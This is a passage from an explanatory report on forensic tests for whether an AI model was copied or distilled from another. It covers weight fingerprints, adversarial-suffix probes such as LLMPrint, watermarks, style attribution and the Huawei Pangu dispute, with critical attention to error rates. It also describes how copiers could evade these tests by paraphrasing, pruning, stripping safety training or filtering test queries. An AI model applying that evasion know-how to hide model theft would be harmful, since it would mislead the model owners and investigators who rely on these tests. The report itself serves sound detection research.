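The tester starts by assuming the null hypothesis that the two models are unrelated, meaning that their developers trained them independently from scratch. He then computes a similarity score for the pair. If the score reaches a threshold, he rejects the null hypothesis and reports that the suspect descends from the source.

A test can wrongly flag an unrelated model or miss a real descendant. Its false positive rate is the share of unrelated models it flags. For descendants, most papers report the share the test catches rather than the share it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging a model reduces false positives but causes the test to miss more descendants.

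Choosing the threshold is difficult because unrelated language models are fairly similar. Their developers use similar designs and train them on much of the same internet text. To interpret even a very high score, the tester therefore has to measure how similar unrelated models usually are, by scoring the source against a group of models known to be independent. In an invented example, these models score 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A threshold three standard deviations above the average would be 0.62, and if the scores follow a bell curve, about one unrelated model in 740 would reach it by chance.

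Many papers also report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't measure how many innocent developers a test would accuse.

Tests also differ in the access they need. Some need the suspect model's weights, which in practice limits them to published models and models that an investigator has seized. Others need only the model's answers, which anyone with an account can collect. A third group falls in between and uses the probabilities that some services report for each possible next word.

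### Comparing the weights

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, proposed a test so simple that most of it consists of one standard library function. It looks at attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier word when it processes the current one. A model has a stack of layers, often several dozen, and the attention mechanism in each layer has four matrices (large tables of weights) called query, key, value and output. The test works as follows:

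1. For each layer, compute the standard deviation of all the numbers in the query matrix, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Do the same for the key, value and output matrices.
2. Arrange the results by depth. A model with 40 layers now has four lists of 40 numbers.
3. Rescale each list so that its mean is zero and its standard deviation is one. Only the shape of the curve remains.
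4. Correlate each of the source's lists with the suspect's corresponding list. If the models have different numbers of layers, stretch the shorter list by interpolation first.

A correlation of 1 means the two curves have the same shape. For example, if one model's query matrices have spreads of 0.020, 0.024, 0.031 and 0.028 in successive layers and another model's spreads are exactly twice as large, the correlation is 1. Reordering the numbers inside a matrix doesn't change its spread, so a copier can't defeat the test that way.

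Yoon and colleagues checked the method on models whose origins nobody disputes. The curves of Nvidia's Nemotron 70B were almost identical to those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which Nvidia built it from. Two community models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also kept that model's curves. These results are decent evidence that the fingerprint survives ordinary fine-tuning.

The evidence that unrelated models look different is much weaker. In a comparison of twelve models, which gives only 66 pairs, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues set no threshold and gave no error rates. They did calculate p-values, but these normally test whether two lists of independent points are uncorrelated, which is different from testing whether two models are unrelated. Neighbouring layers are likely to have similar spreads, so the points aren't independent, and two smooth curves can correlate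 strongly by chance. The method also discards nearly all the information in the weights, since it reduces a matrix with millions of entries to a single number.

*SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint made from the singular values and eigenvalues of attention weights, numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches its input. The fingerprint still identified Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as derived from Qwen after very extensive further training on code. But the claim that it avoids false positives is based on tests of ten unrelated models, which make 45 pairs.

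### Asking the suspect questions

When the suspect model is available only as an online service, the tester has to find questions that the original model answers in a distinctive way. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLMPrint, a method that constructs such questions.

The tester, who needs full access to the source model, picks about 300 pairs of words. Each pair gets a prompt that begins "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with a string of characters. A search program adjusts the string step by step to make the source model slightly more likely to output the first word than the second, while keeping other words unlikely. The difference has to be slight because a large one might reflect ordinary English, which every model has learned, whereas a slight one is an accident of the source model's weights. Models built from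 those weights tend to keep the same slight preference, while unrelated models may favor either word.

He then sends each prompt to the suspect model 100 times and records which of the two words comes up more often. The score is the share of the 300 preferences on which the source and suspect models agree. To set the threshold, he scores a group of unrelated models and takes their average score plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

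Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five open models and about 700 variants that other people had made from them, 463 by further training and 230 by quantisation (storing the weights as coarser numbers to save memory). Using only the models' answers, LLMPrint caught between 81 and 98 per cent of the descendants, depending on the model and the type of change, and wrongly flagged at most 1.5 per cent of models that were not descendants. Most of the descendants it missed had deteriorated, so a copier would have little reason to want them. The missed descendants of Mistral 7B, for example, had lost about a fifth of their parent's performance on general tests.

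In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use ordinary multiple-choice questions instead. From 3,000 questions in a public exam set, they select 40 to which the source model confidently gives the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options. They also prefer questions that an unrelated model answers differently. Teachers who suspect copying also look for shared odd mistakes, since two pupils can both know the right answer without copying. The name comes from the scholarly practice of comparing the variants that manuscripts share to work out which was copied from which.

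In one example, selecting the questions made it easier to tell a descendant from an unrelated model. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version and with Qwen3-1.7B, which they class as unrelated although it comes from the same company. The instruction-tuned version matched Qwen-2.5-7B's answer on 32 of 40 random questions, and Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 21. On the 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Guessing blindly among the four options would give about 10 matches.

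The full benchmark has 56 public models in seven families, which give 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, Stemma caught 86 of the 98 related pairs (88 per cent). It caught 93.5 per cent in a second trial where the suspects ran with different instructions and settings, as they would in commercial services.

Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMPrint on their benchmark, where it detected only 7 of the 98. Its AUC was 0.516, barely better than chance and far below the rates Hu and colleagues had reported. This is partly because many fingerprints came from models given plain text, while the suspects received the same prompts inside a chat format, which adds text around the question. But LLMPrint detected only 14 per cent even when source and suspect both used chat formats. Differences in sampling settings may also have contributed.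 In their own tests, Hu and colleagues had found that an older method, TRAP, wrongly flagged half or more of unrelated models. Inventors have reason to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so before relying on one of these tests, a government should have a neutral party measure it under the conditions in which it will be used.

### Why unrelated models can look alike

A tester who has the suspect model's weights can also run the model and examine its hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that each layer alters as text passes through the model. Several published fingerprinting methods compare two models' hidden states on the same texts and treat strong similarity as a sign that one was built from the other.

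*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two faults in this approach. First, the similarity measure most of these methods use gives scores that are too high when there are few texts and many numbers per text. With 200 texts and 8,192 numbers each, two sets of random noise scored 0.976 out of 1. A known correction reduces this to 0.001. Second, even after the correction, seven models with no common ancestor scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other, above the 0.5 that one leading method, REEF, uses as its boundary. When Tang and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so most of the excess came from training, because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways.

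At a threshold of 0.5, REEF wrongly flagged all 672 unrelated pairs of models in one benchmark as related, and two similar methods flagged 98 and 71 per cent of them. A higher threshold would reduce these errors but wouldn't fix REEF, because some unrelated pairs score higher than some related ones. For example, one small Qwen model scored as more similar to an unrelated Qwen model than to its own instruction-tuned version.

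Tang and colleagues' own test measures how strongly each layer alters the hidden state, how that strength varies between neighbouring layers, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. It made no errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Stemma's benchmark has the same size and structure, so the difference between the 98 copies this test caught and the 86 Stemma caught gives a rough idea of how much access to the suspect's weights helps.

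Another fingerprint uses a model's safety training. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, run a model on harmful and harmless requests, average its hidden states for each group and subtract one average from the other to get a direction inside the model that corresponds to refusing. They correctly assigned all 76 derivatives they tested to six families of base models. This task is easier than it seems, because the right family was always among the six and the program only had to choose the closest. Xu and Sheng report that REEF also scored 100 per cent on a similar task with 48 models. So REEF can pick the nearest of six candidates but, as Tang and colleagues found, cannot tell when none of them is the parent, which is the situation in which a false accusation happens. Xu and Sheng suggest a rejection threshold of 0.2, which correctly excluded eight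 independently trained models, but those models form only 28 pairs.

Shared training data is another innocent cause of similarity, and Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured its effect in *TokenPrint*. They gave 32 open models 250 short factual prompts and recorded each model's 20 most likely next words, as read just before the final layer. These lists overlapped by 0.39 on average for models fine-tuned from a shared base, and by 0.48 for models that were trained on identical data but had no weights in common. Each average covers only three pairs, but the effect also appeared between models from different organisations and with quite different designs. The AUC for recognising members of the same family was 0.86. When Wu and colleagues looked for the parents of five models whose ancestry DeepSeek had published, the true parent was always among the top two candidates but came first only once. A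 test like this could narrow a search, but it might well wrongly flag a company that trained on the same public collection of text as its rival.

| Method | What the tester needs from the suspect | Descendants recognised | Unrelated models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fingerprint | Weights | All known cases shown, no rate given | No rate given |
| Refusal vectors | Weights | 76 of 76 matched to the right family | None of 28 pairs |
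| Computational trajectories | Weights | 98 of 98 | None of 672 pairs |
| LLMPrint, by its inventors | Answers | 81 to 98% | Up to 1.5% |
| LLMPrint, rerun by Stemma's inventors | Answers | 7 of 98 | 1%, by choice of threshold |
| Stemma | Answers | 86 of 98 | 1%, by choice of threshold |
| TokenPrint | Probable next words, usually read inside the model | AUC 0.86 | No threshold set |

### What weakens the tests

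Even ordinary development damages some fingerprints. Tang and colleagues ran several tests on smaller models that other developers had made from Llama 2 by pruning, which removes parts of a network. Comparing weights directly showed almost no similarity, because the matrices no longer matched up, but the layer-to-layer test stayed stable. Very long further training also lowered the scores from direct comparisons. Yoon and colleagues don't guarantee their fingerprint for models with fewer than a billion weights, because chance has more influence on the spread of values in a small matrix.

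Refusal vectors depend on safety training, so removing that training weakens them. In two models where this was done, similarity to the original fell to about 0.5, still far above the level of unrelated models. Pruning weakened the vectors more, and a pruned Llama model scored only about 0.3 against its siblings. Tests that use a model's answers can be affected by anything the operator of a service puts between the user and the model. A chat format can be enough, as the rerun of LLMPrint suggests, and an operator could also filter out questions that look like a test. An attentive operator would notice the 30,000 requests LLMPrint needs to examine one suspect, whereas Stemma needs 160.

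Deliberate evasion is harder to assess. Hu and colleagues found that a copier who had the exact test prompts could evade LLMPrint completely, while one who knew only the general idea of the method almost never could. Zhang and colleagues did not test Stemma against a copier who adapts to it, and they acknowledge that its public question set is a weakness. Testers should therefore keep their questions secret, though this may cause difficulty in court, where the accused will want to examine them.

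### The Pangu Pro MoE case

The intrinsic fingerprint became known through an accusation against the Chinese company Huawei. On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model it said it had developed on its own Ascend chips. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper claimed that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B.

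Qwen-2.5 14B is a "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every word. Pangu is a mixture of experts, which splits part of each layer into many blocks and uses only a few of them at a time. A developer can turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by reusing its weights and training further, a process called upcycling, and HonestAGI thought Huawei had done this. The correlations between the two models averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. The feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each word separately, also had very similar curves. As a precedent, Yoon and colleagues pointed to a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and that model had kept the smaller one's pattern.

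There was also evidence outside the weights. Huawei's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025). The same source says the post's unnamed writer claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important architectural innovations of its own, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. This is a reasonable answer to the copyright notice, because programmers often reuse published code for running a model, and that code doesn't show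 where the weights came from.

Critics of the method pointed out that other pairs of models also have similar curves. In reply, HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint* page conceded that some models overlap in their value and output matrices, but argued that Pangu matched Qwen almost everywhere, including in smaller components that the paper had not relied on. It said that one or two matches could be a coincidence, but not so many. However, the matches may not be independent evidence. A layer's matrices are trained together, on the same data and under the same settings, so whatever makes one curve similar could make the others similar too.

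A bigger problem is that the paper gives no error rate, so readers can't tell how often two independently trained models would reach a correlation of 0.927. Within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues describe as natural variation, expected even among models that share infrastructure and training methods. If Alibaba separately trained the models in any of the pairs near 0.9, then 0.927 is less unusual than it looks next to the typical 0.3 to 0.7. Part of the argument is also circular. Huawei said it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens (the paper's conclusion gives 15 trillion), and Yoon and colleagues cite the match as proof that their fingerprint survives training on that scale, but the match proves this only if Pangu came from Qwen.

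Someone removed the analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. The correlations were unusual enough to justify an investigation, but not to support the paper's charge that Huawei had fabricated its technical report. Whether Huawei built its model from Qwen remains unresolved. Huawei could settle this by letting an outsider inspect versions saved from the start of training, which would show whether training began with random weights or Qwen's. Because both models are public, anyone can also compare them using a test with a measured error rate. Proof that the model came from Qwen would show that Huawei's account of its origin was false, but would not by itself show a breach of licence.

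A technique from November 2026 might help with disputes like this one. Before training starts, a program fills a model's matrices with pseudorandom numbers, and some of these can survive training. The researcher Will Depue reproduced 445 complete rows of these starting values, bit for bit, in the published weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, according to Fakti's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets*. He wanted to identify the chips used to generate the values, and his results matched the declared hardware for all 24 models he could check. The surviving values could in principle also link a copy to its source, because a developer who starts from someone else's weights inherits any starting values left in them. However, two developers could share starting values without copying if they used the same software, the same kind of chip and the same seed (the number that starts the random sequence), and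 programmers tend to choose the same few seeds.

### Screening a hundred thousand models

In the Pangu case, somebody already suspected a particular model. A government might prefer to search for copies by testing every model on a public hosting site, but then even a small false positive rate would be a serious problem.

Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models, of which 50 are unlicensed copies of one company's model. A test that catches 95 per cent of copies will find 47 or 48 of them. If its false positive rate is 1 per cent, it will also flag about 1,000 of the other 99,950 models, so fewer than one in twenty flagged models will be a copy. At a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, it would wrongly flag only about 10, and more than four in five flagged models would be copies. A site of this size is realistic. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during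 2025* reports that users uploaded nearly 6,000 fine-tuned models to Hugging Face, the main hosting site, in April 2025, a rate that would add 100,000 in under a year and a half.

The government would presumably want to protect more than one source model, and each additional source gives every innocent model another chance of being wrongly flagged. With 100 sources, a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent per comparison again produces about 1,000 false alarms. Many of the hosted models are also lawful and openly declared descendants of open models. The test would correctly identify them as descendants, but someone would then have to read the licences to confirm that the copying was lawful.

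None of the studies comes close to demonstrating a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. If a test makes no errors on 300 independent unrelated pairs, its true false positive rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a test with that rate would get through 300 pairs without an error roughly one time in twenty. In general, the upper bound is about three divided by the number of pairs, which gives about 0.45 per cent for Tang and colleagues' 672 error-free pairs. That figure is too low, because the pairs are not independent. The models belong to seven families, and if Llama does not resemble Falcon, then Llama's descendants will probably not resemble Falcon's either. Seven families form only 21 pairings, and if only those count as independent, the upper bound rises to about 13 per cent. Hu and colleagues' study has the same problem, because the unrelated models for each source all descend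 from the few other base models in the study.

To show that the false-positive rate is at most 0.01 per cent, a researcher would need to test about 30,000 independent pairs without an error, and developers have probably not trained enough unrelated large models from scratch for that. The alternative is to assume that the scores of unrelated models follow a bell curve and set the threshold 3.7 standard deviations above their average. The assumption must then hold at the far end of the curve, where there is the least data to check it. This method also fails if a few of the innocent models share training data with the source, as TokenPrint's results suggest some will.

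The same tests are far more useful when investigators already have a reason to suspect a particular model. If other evidence puts the probability that a model is a copy at 50 per cent, a positive result from a test that catches 95 per cent of copies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models raises it to about 99 per cent. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's score as the only basis for attribution or enforcement, and this calculation supports the warning because the probability after a positive result depends on the other evidence.

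### Stolen models that nobody can test

Every study described here used openly published models as its sources. Anyone can download such a model's weights and make a fingerprint, but only the owner can make one for a closed model such as Claude, because the methods need the source's weights, hidden states or exact probabilities. A government can therefore test for a stolen closed model only if the owner has supplied a fingerprint. The owner would also have to make one for each important version, including unreleased ones, since a thief may take one of those.

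A model's owner can supply a fingerprint without handing over the model. Tang and colleagues' fingerprints take up less than a third of a megabyte, and Stemma's consist of 40 questions with the source model's answers. But whoever receives such a file, even a public laboratory, has to trust that it came from the owner's model. A dishonest company could choose questions that happen to fit a competitor's model and then accuse the competitor of theft. Xu and Sheng propose a cryptographic proof that a fingerprint came from a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights, but so far they describe it as a theoretical framework.

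Testers may also have no access to the thief's model. Someone who copies open weights usually publishes the result or sells access to it, so testers can at least ask it questions. A state that steals a closed model to write malware or analyse intelligence has no reason to let outsiders use it, and even Stemma needs 160 answers from the model it tests.

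## Traces left by training on another model's outputs

A distilled model shares no weights with its teacher. Its developer trains their own base model on text the teacher generated, so the tests that identify modified copies of Qwen or Llama do not detect the distillation. The only evidence is the finished model's behaviour, meaning the text it produces and the probability it assigns to a given text. Behaviour is harder to interpret than weights because shared training data can also make two models behave alike, as the TokenPrint results showed.

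In that study, Wu and colleagues found an average overlap of only 0.22 between models with no documented connection, less than half that of models with identical training data. In one pair trained on the same data, the resemblance passed half its eventual peak within the first 1 per cent of training, when the models could answer almost none of the factual questions. The resemblance therefore came from the data rather than from both models having learned the right answers. An investigator who finds that a suspect model resembles Claude must rule out shared sources before concluding that one learned from the other.

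### Watermarks that pass to the student

A provider can make its text easier to trace by adding a pattern that other sources lack. In the best-known kind of watermark, the provider holds a secret key. Before the model chooses each word, a program combines the key with the previous two words and uses the result to put a random quarter of the vocabulary on a "green" list. It then makes the green words somewhat more likely. The list changes with every pair of preceding words, so readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recompute the lists and count. Ordinary text contains about 25 per cent green words and watermarked text many more. (Strictly, the program works on tokens.)

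Researchers developed these watermarks to recognise text written by AI. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that the watermarks also leave traces in any model trained on the text. The student model becomes slightly more likely to choose the same green words after the same pairs of words.

The teacher was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, which wrote 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The researchers mixed watermarked and unmarked text in different proportions and trained an older 7-billion-weight Llama model on each mixture. To test each student, they gave it watermarked text it had not been trained on and counted how often the model's most likely next word was green. They used this count to calculate a p-value, the probability that a model with no exposure to the watermark would score at least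 as high by chance. When 5 per cent of the training text carried the watermark, the p-value was below one in 100,000.

That version of the test needs the student's internal predictions. When the tester had only the student's written answers, about 10 per cent of the training text had to carry the watermark, and the tester had to ask the student roughly 10,000 questions. If the teacher's owner had kept the exact text the copier received, 1 per cent was enough, even with written answers alone.

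The test needs a lot of text to detect a small excess of green words. Suppose 26 per cent of the student's words are green instead of 25. A 20-word sentence would then contain 5.2 green words on average instead of 5, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. But the expected excess grows in proportion to the number of words, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so the excess becomes detectable in a long enough text.

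| Words scored | Green words expected by chance | Green words found | Standard deviations above chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5.2 on average | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 260 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 26,000 | 7.3 | about 1 in 7 trillion |

The calculation treats every word as separate evidence, which is wrong when text repeats. If the tester's question contains a green phrase and the student repeats it, the phrase adds to the count even if the student learned nothing from the watermarked model. When Sander and colleagues left such repeats in, models that had never trained on watermarked text got average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ in the version of the test that uses written answers. To a court, that would have looked like near-certain proof against an innocent developer. After they removed the repeats, the averages were between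 0.42 and 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) uses the same test and also removes repeats.

Mixing in other data weakens the signal. If a tenth of the training text carries the watermark and the excess shrinks in proportion, from one percentage point to a tenth of one, the tester needs a hundred times as many words for the same p-value. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. Each green list depends on the two words before it, so the watermark survives only where three words in a row are unchanged. If a copier's program replaces one word in five at random, about half of these triples survive (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The excess then halves, and the tester needs four times as many words. A thorough rewrite would leave almost no watermark to detect. Sander and colleagues found that the p-value eventually stops falling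 as the tester adds text, so more text can't always make up for a weak signal.

They named rephrasing as a possible defence but did not test it. They found that a second round of training, on conversations written by people, raised the average p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ in a student whose first training text was 10 per cent watermarked. This is much weaker evidence, but still strong. However, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which later training often weakened or removed such watermarks.

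A more recent design puts the watermark in the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, so that a thief who runs the stolen model unknowingly produces marked text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes what happens if the thief hides the stolen model and publishes only a student distilled from it. The stolen model, acting as teacher, wrote 512-token continuations of 40,000 passages from the web, and an 8-billion-weight Llama model was trained on them. The test flagged 79 per cent of the student's texts with one teacher and 81 per cent with another, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 per cent of texts from control students, whose teachers had no watermark. Several texts together are much stronger evidence than one. If the texts are independent, the chance that at least five out of ten from an innocent model would be flagged is about one in eight million. However, this student was trained only on watermarked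 text, which makes detection easier than in Sander and colleagues' study, where 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked.

A watermark also helps only if the provider was using it when the copier collected the answers. It works best on text with many possible wordings and less well on code and calculations, where a line or step often has only one correct form. Coding is among the abilities that the Chinese firms targeted.

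### Recognising the teacher by its style

Without a watermark, an investigator has to rely on patterns in the teacher model's writing. Shared vocabulary is a poor guide because it depends mostly on the subject. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that overlapping word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher, but that student models reproduced their teachers' typical grammatical patterns.

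*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test called SCOUT, which needs only the models' written answers. The tester gives the same questions to the suspect model and to several candidate teachers. A program replaces each word in the answers with its part of speech, so that "the answer is therefore seven" becomes article, noun, verb, adverb, number. It counts every run of three, four or five labels and averages the counts into a profile for each candidate, leaving out the patterns that all candidates use about equally.

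The program then measures how close the suspect's answers are to each profile. Some models write so conventionally that any model's text is close to theirs, so the program corrects each score for how close the other candidates' text usually comes to that profile. If the best corrected score beats the runner-up by a set margin, that candidate is the presumed teacher; otherwise, the test doesn't identify one.

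Jang and colleagues tried SCOUT on 12 models that DeepSeek had openly distilled from its R1 model and that other groups had then trained further. SCOUT picked R1 as the source from ten candidates for all 12, using either maths questions or ordinary conversation. Ten of the 12 had received no more R1 text during the later training, so R1's style had survived it. Two hundred questions were more than enough, and five were usually sufficient.

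This is good evidence that a teacher's style lasts, but not that the test avoids false accusations, because R1 was always among the candidates. To address that problem, the group distilled small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion weights, from three known teachers and ran the test with and without the true teacher among the candidates. With the teacher included, SCOUT identified it for 18 of 19 students trained on maths and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. With the teacher removed, it produced no false accusations. But no errors in 19 cases is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 15 per cent, and the 19 students came from only four base models and three teachers.

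SCOUT was much worse at identifying the exact teacher when the candidates included closely related models. This would matter because a provider may sell several generations of a model at once. Further training can also erase the signs of an earlier teacher, so a negative result does not rule out copying. Jang and colleagues did not test SCOUT against a copier who deliberately changes the style, and they recommend using its results only alongside independent evidence.

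Rawat and colleagues compare the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they measure how much better the new version predicts that teacher's answers than the old version did. Suppose the typical probability given to each word rises from 20 to 30 per cent for R1's answers, but only from 20 to 21 per cent for Claude's. R1 is then the more likely teacher. The comparison cancels out whatever both versions learned from the web. A test without it, which picked the teacher whose text the student gave the highest probability, failed for every student of two of the three teachers.

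The signal appears remarkably early. One small Qwen model carried a recognisable trace of its teacher after training on only 32 of the teacher's answers. In the full experiment, with 19 students and about 1,000 answers each, the true teacher always ranked first. The stricter test, which also has to decide whether any candidate taught the student at all, confirmed 13 of the 19 and made no false accusations. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold without using the teacher in question, it wrongly accused a candidate in 5 of 19 cases. Jang and colleagues ran the same method on maths students and got worse results, with 11 correct identifications and 3 false accusations, or 10 false accusations when the teacher was new. (As with LLMPrint, a rival's rerun was less flattering than the inventors' own trial.)

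When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's step-by-step reasoning and used only its final answers, the method never identified R1. This is a more serious obstacle for the American companies. OpenAI and others hide their models' full reasoning, so an outside investigator would often have only final answers or summaries to compare. The provider could compare the full reasoning, but it would then be testing its own accusation.

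*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes favouring test inputs on which the student is unusually confident, because the student and teacher may have overfitted to the same inputs.

### Looking for particular questions in the training data

Usage records show that a copier collected a model's answers, but not whether the copier trained another model on them. A provider that has kept the questions can check the suspected copy for signs that it was trained on them. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the question, not the original model's answer. The test was designed to catch models trained on exam questions, but it would work equally well on questions from a provider's log.

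A student model tends to assign very high probabilities to the tokens in its answer if it was trained on the question. To test for this, the tester asks the question and has the model choose its most probable token at each step. For each of the first 300 tokens, the tester records how far the probability fell short of 1, then raises that shortfall to the power 0.6, which gives small shortfalls more weight, and averages the results. A token with a probability of 0.99 contributes 0.06, and one with 0.60 contributes 0.58. A low average suggests that the model was trained on the question.

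In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four fifths of a set of reasoning problems called S1 and kept the rest for comparison. The test distinguished seen from unseen questions with an AUC of 0.918. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unseen questions, it caught 47 per cent of the seen ones. That would be weak evidence about any one question, but a provider could test many. If a provider tested 100 independent questions from its log, it could expect about 47 flags for a student that had trained on them and about one for a model that had not. The chance of ten or more flags for a model that had not trained on them would be less than one in ten million.

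The method did much worse on S1.1, a related set of problems, where the AUC was 0.65 for the same model and 0.56, barely better than guessing, for a smaller one. It also needs the probabilities the suspect model assigns to words, which an online service may not reveal. A provider would have to find or write comparison questions of the same kind and difficulty that the copier never sent, whereas the experiments took seen and unseen questions from the same collection. Many developers train on the same public problems, so a model's familiarity with a question does not show whose answer it learned.

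The teacher's exact answers would be better evidence. Sander and colleagues found that an owner who has them, along with full access to the student, can reach a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ with a similar test, even without a watermark. This is a strong reason for owners to keep records of suspicious traffic.

| Test | Students | Text from the teacher | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues: watermark | 7 billion weights | 14 million tokens, 5% watermarked | p-value below 1 in 100,000 | In line with chance |
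| *WoE Wrote It?*: watermark | 8 billion weights, two teachers | 40,000 texts, about 20 million tokens | 79 to 81% of texts | 1.3 to 1.4% of texts |
| Jang and colleagues: style | 19 with 1.5 to 4 billion weights | Answers to maths problems | 18 of 19 students | None of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues: change since an earlier version | 19 with 1.5 to 4 billion weights | About 1,000 answers each | 13 of 19 students | None of 19, or 5 of 19 with a new teacher |
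| Zhang, Choi and colleagues: familiar questions | 32 billion weights | Four fifths of the S1 problems | 47% of questions | 1%, by choice of threshold |

### Innocent explanations and second-hand copying

A chatbot introducing itself as ChatGPT or Claude is the best-known sign of distillation, but also one of the weakest. A model learns its name only from its training text, and the web is full of conversations in which a chatbot gives its name. A careful distiller can delete every mention of the teacher with a simple search, so a model that gives the wrong name may well come from an honest developer who didn't clean the training data. The name may also be correct, because the service may be passing on another model's answers. Anthropic says Moonshot did this with Claude, and testing those answers would have shown a perfect match with Claude but revealed nothing about Moonshot's own model.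 Where a developer has published its model's weights, investigators should test those instead.

AI output on the web can make the more careful tests misleading too. A watermark test shows that a model trained on marked text but not how the developer obtained it. The text may have come from public pages or from hired workers who used a chatbot to write it, as Sander and colleagues point out. One check is to run the same test on other models from the same period. If they all show the trace, the web is the likely source. A provider could also watermark the text it sends to suspect accounts with a separate secret key. That text would rarely reach the open web, so finding the mark in a student model would point to those accounts as the source.

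Indirect influence through another model is harder to rule out. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce some of its early training data, and Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude. If K2.5 learned from Claude's answers, a model that learned from K2.5 might write a little like Claude even if its developer never used Claude.

Chains like this are common. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a program that reads a model's public documentation, lists the models and datasets that contributed to it, and then does the same for each of those. For four well-documented releases, the program found 1,060 such links, in chains of up to eight steps. For instance, part of the training data for the model DR Tulu traced back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through ScholarQA. Some of the links surprised the models'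 developers. The true number is probably higher, because the program can find only disclosed links.

Rawat and colleagues had the same problem when they applied their method to well-known models. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba, looked most like a student of DeepSeek's R1. R1 in turn looked like a student of OpenAI's o1 or of an earlier QwQ. R1's output also contained unusual typographical characters like those in o1's, a trait that students distilled from o1 pick up. But OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, came out closest to R1 and the earlier QwQ. It is likelier that all of these models carry traces of o1, or that the comparison failed because the only earlier OpenAI model available for it was the very old GPT-2, than that OpenAI copied Chinese models. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the research and has publicly accused DeepSeek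 of distillation, so an independent group should repeat the work on R1 before anyone relies on it.

Questions from a provider's log could help to distinguish direct from second-hand copying. A firm that distilled Claude directly trained its model on the questions it sent to Claude, which are in Anthropic's log. If a second firm then distilled that model, it probably used questions of its own, so its model would show no particular signs of training on the logged ones.

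### How much distillation adds

Proving that distillation took place does not show how much the copier gained, which affects how much effort governments should put into stopping it. Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns works out at roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. It is hard to say whether the total is large. It is between 1 and 3 per cent of the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei says it used to train Pangu, but many times the few billion that a developer might use for supervised fine-tuning. People who disagree about distillation may partly be thinking of different phases of training.

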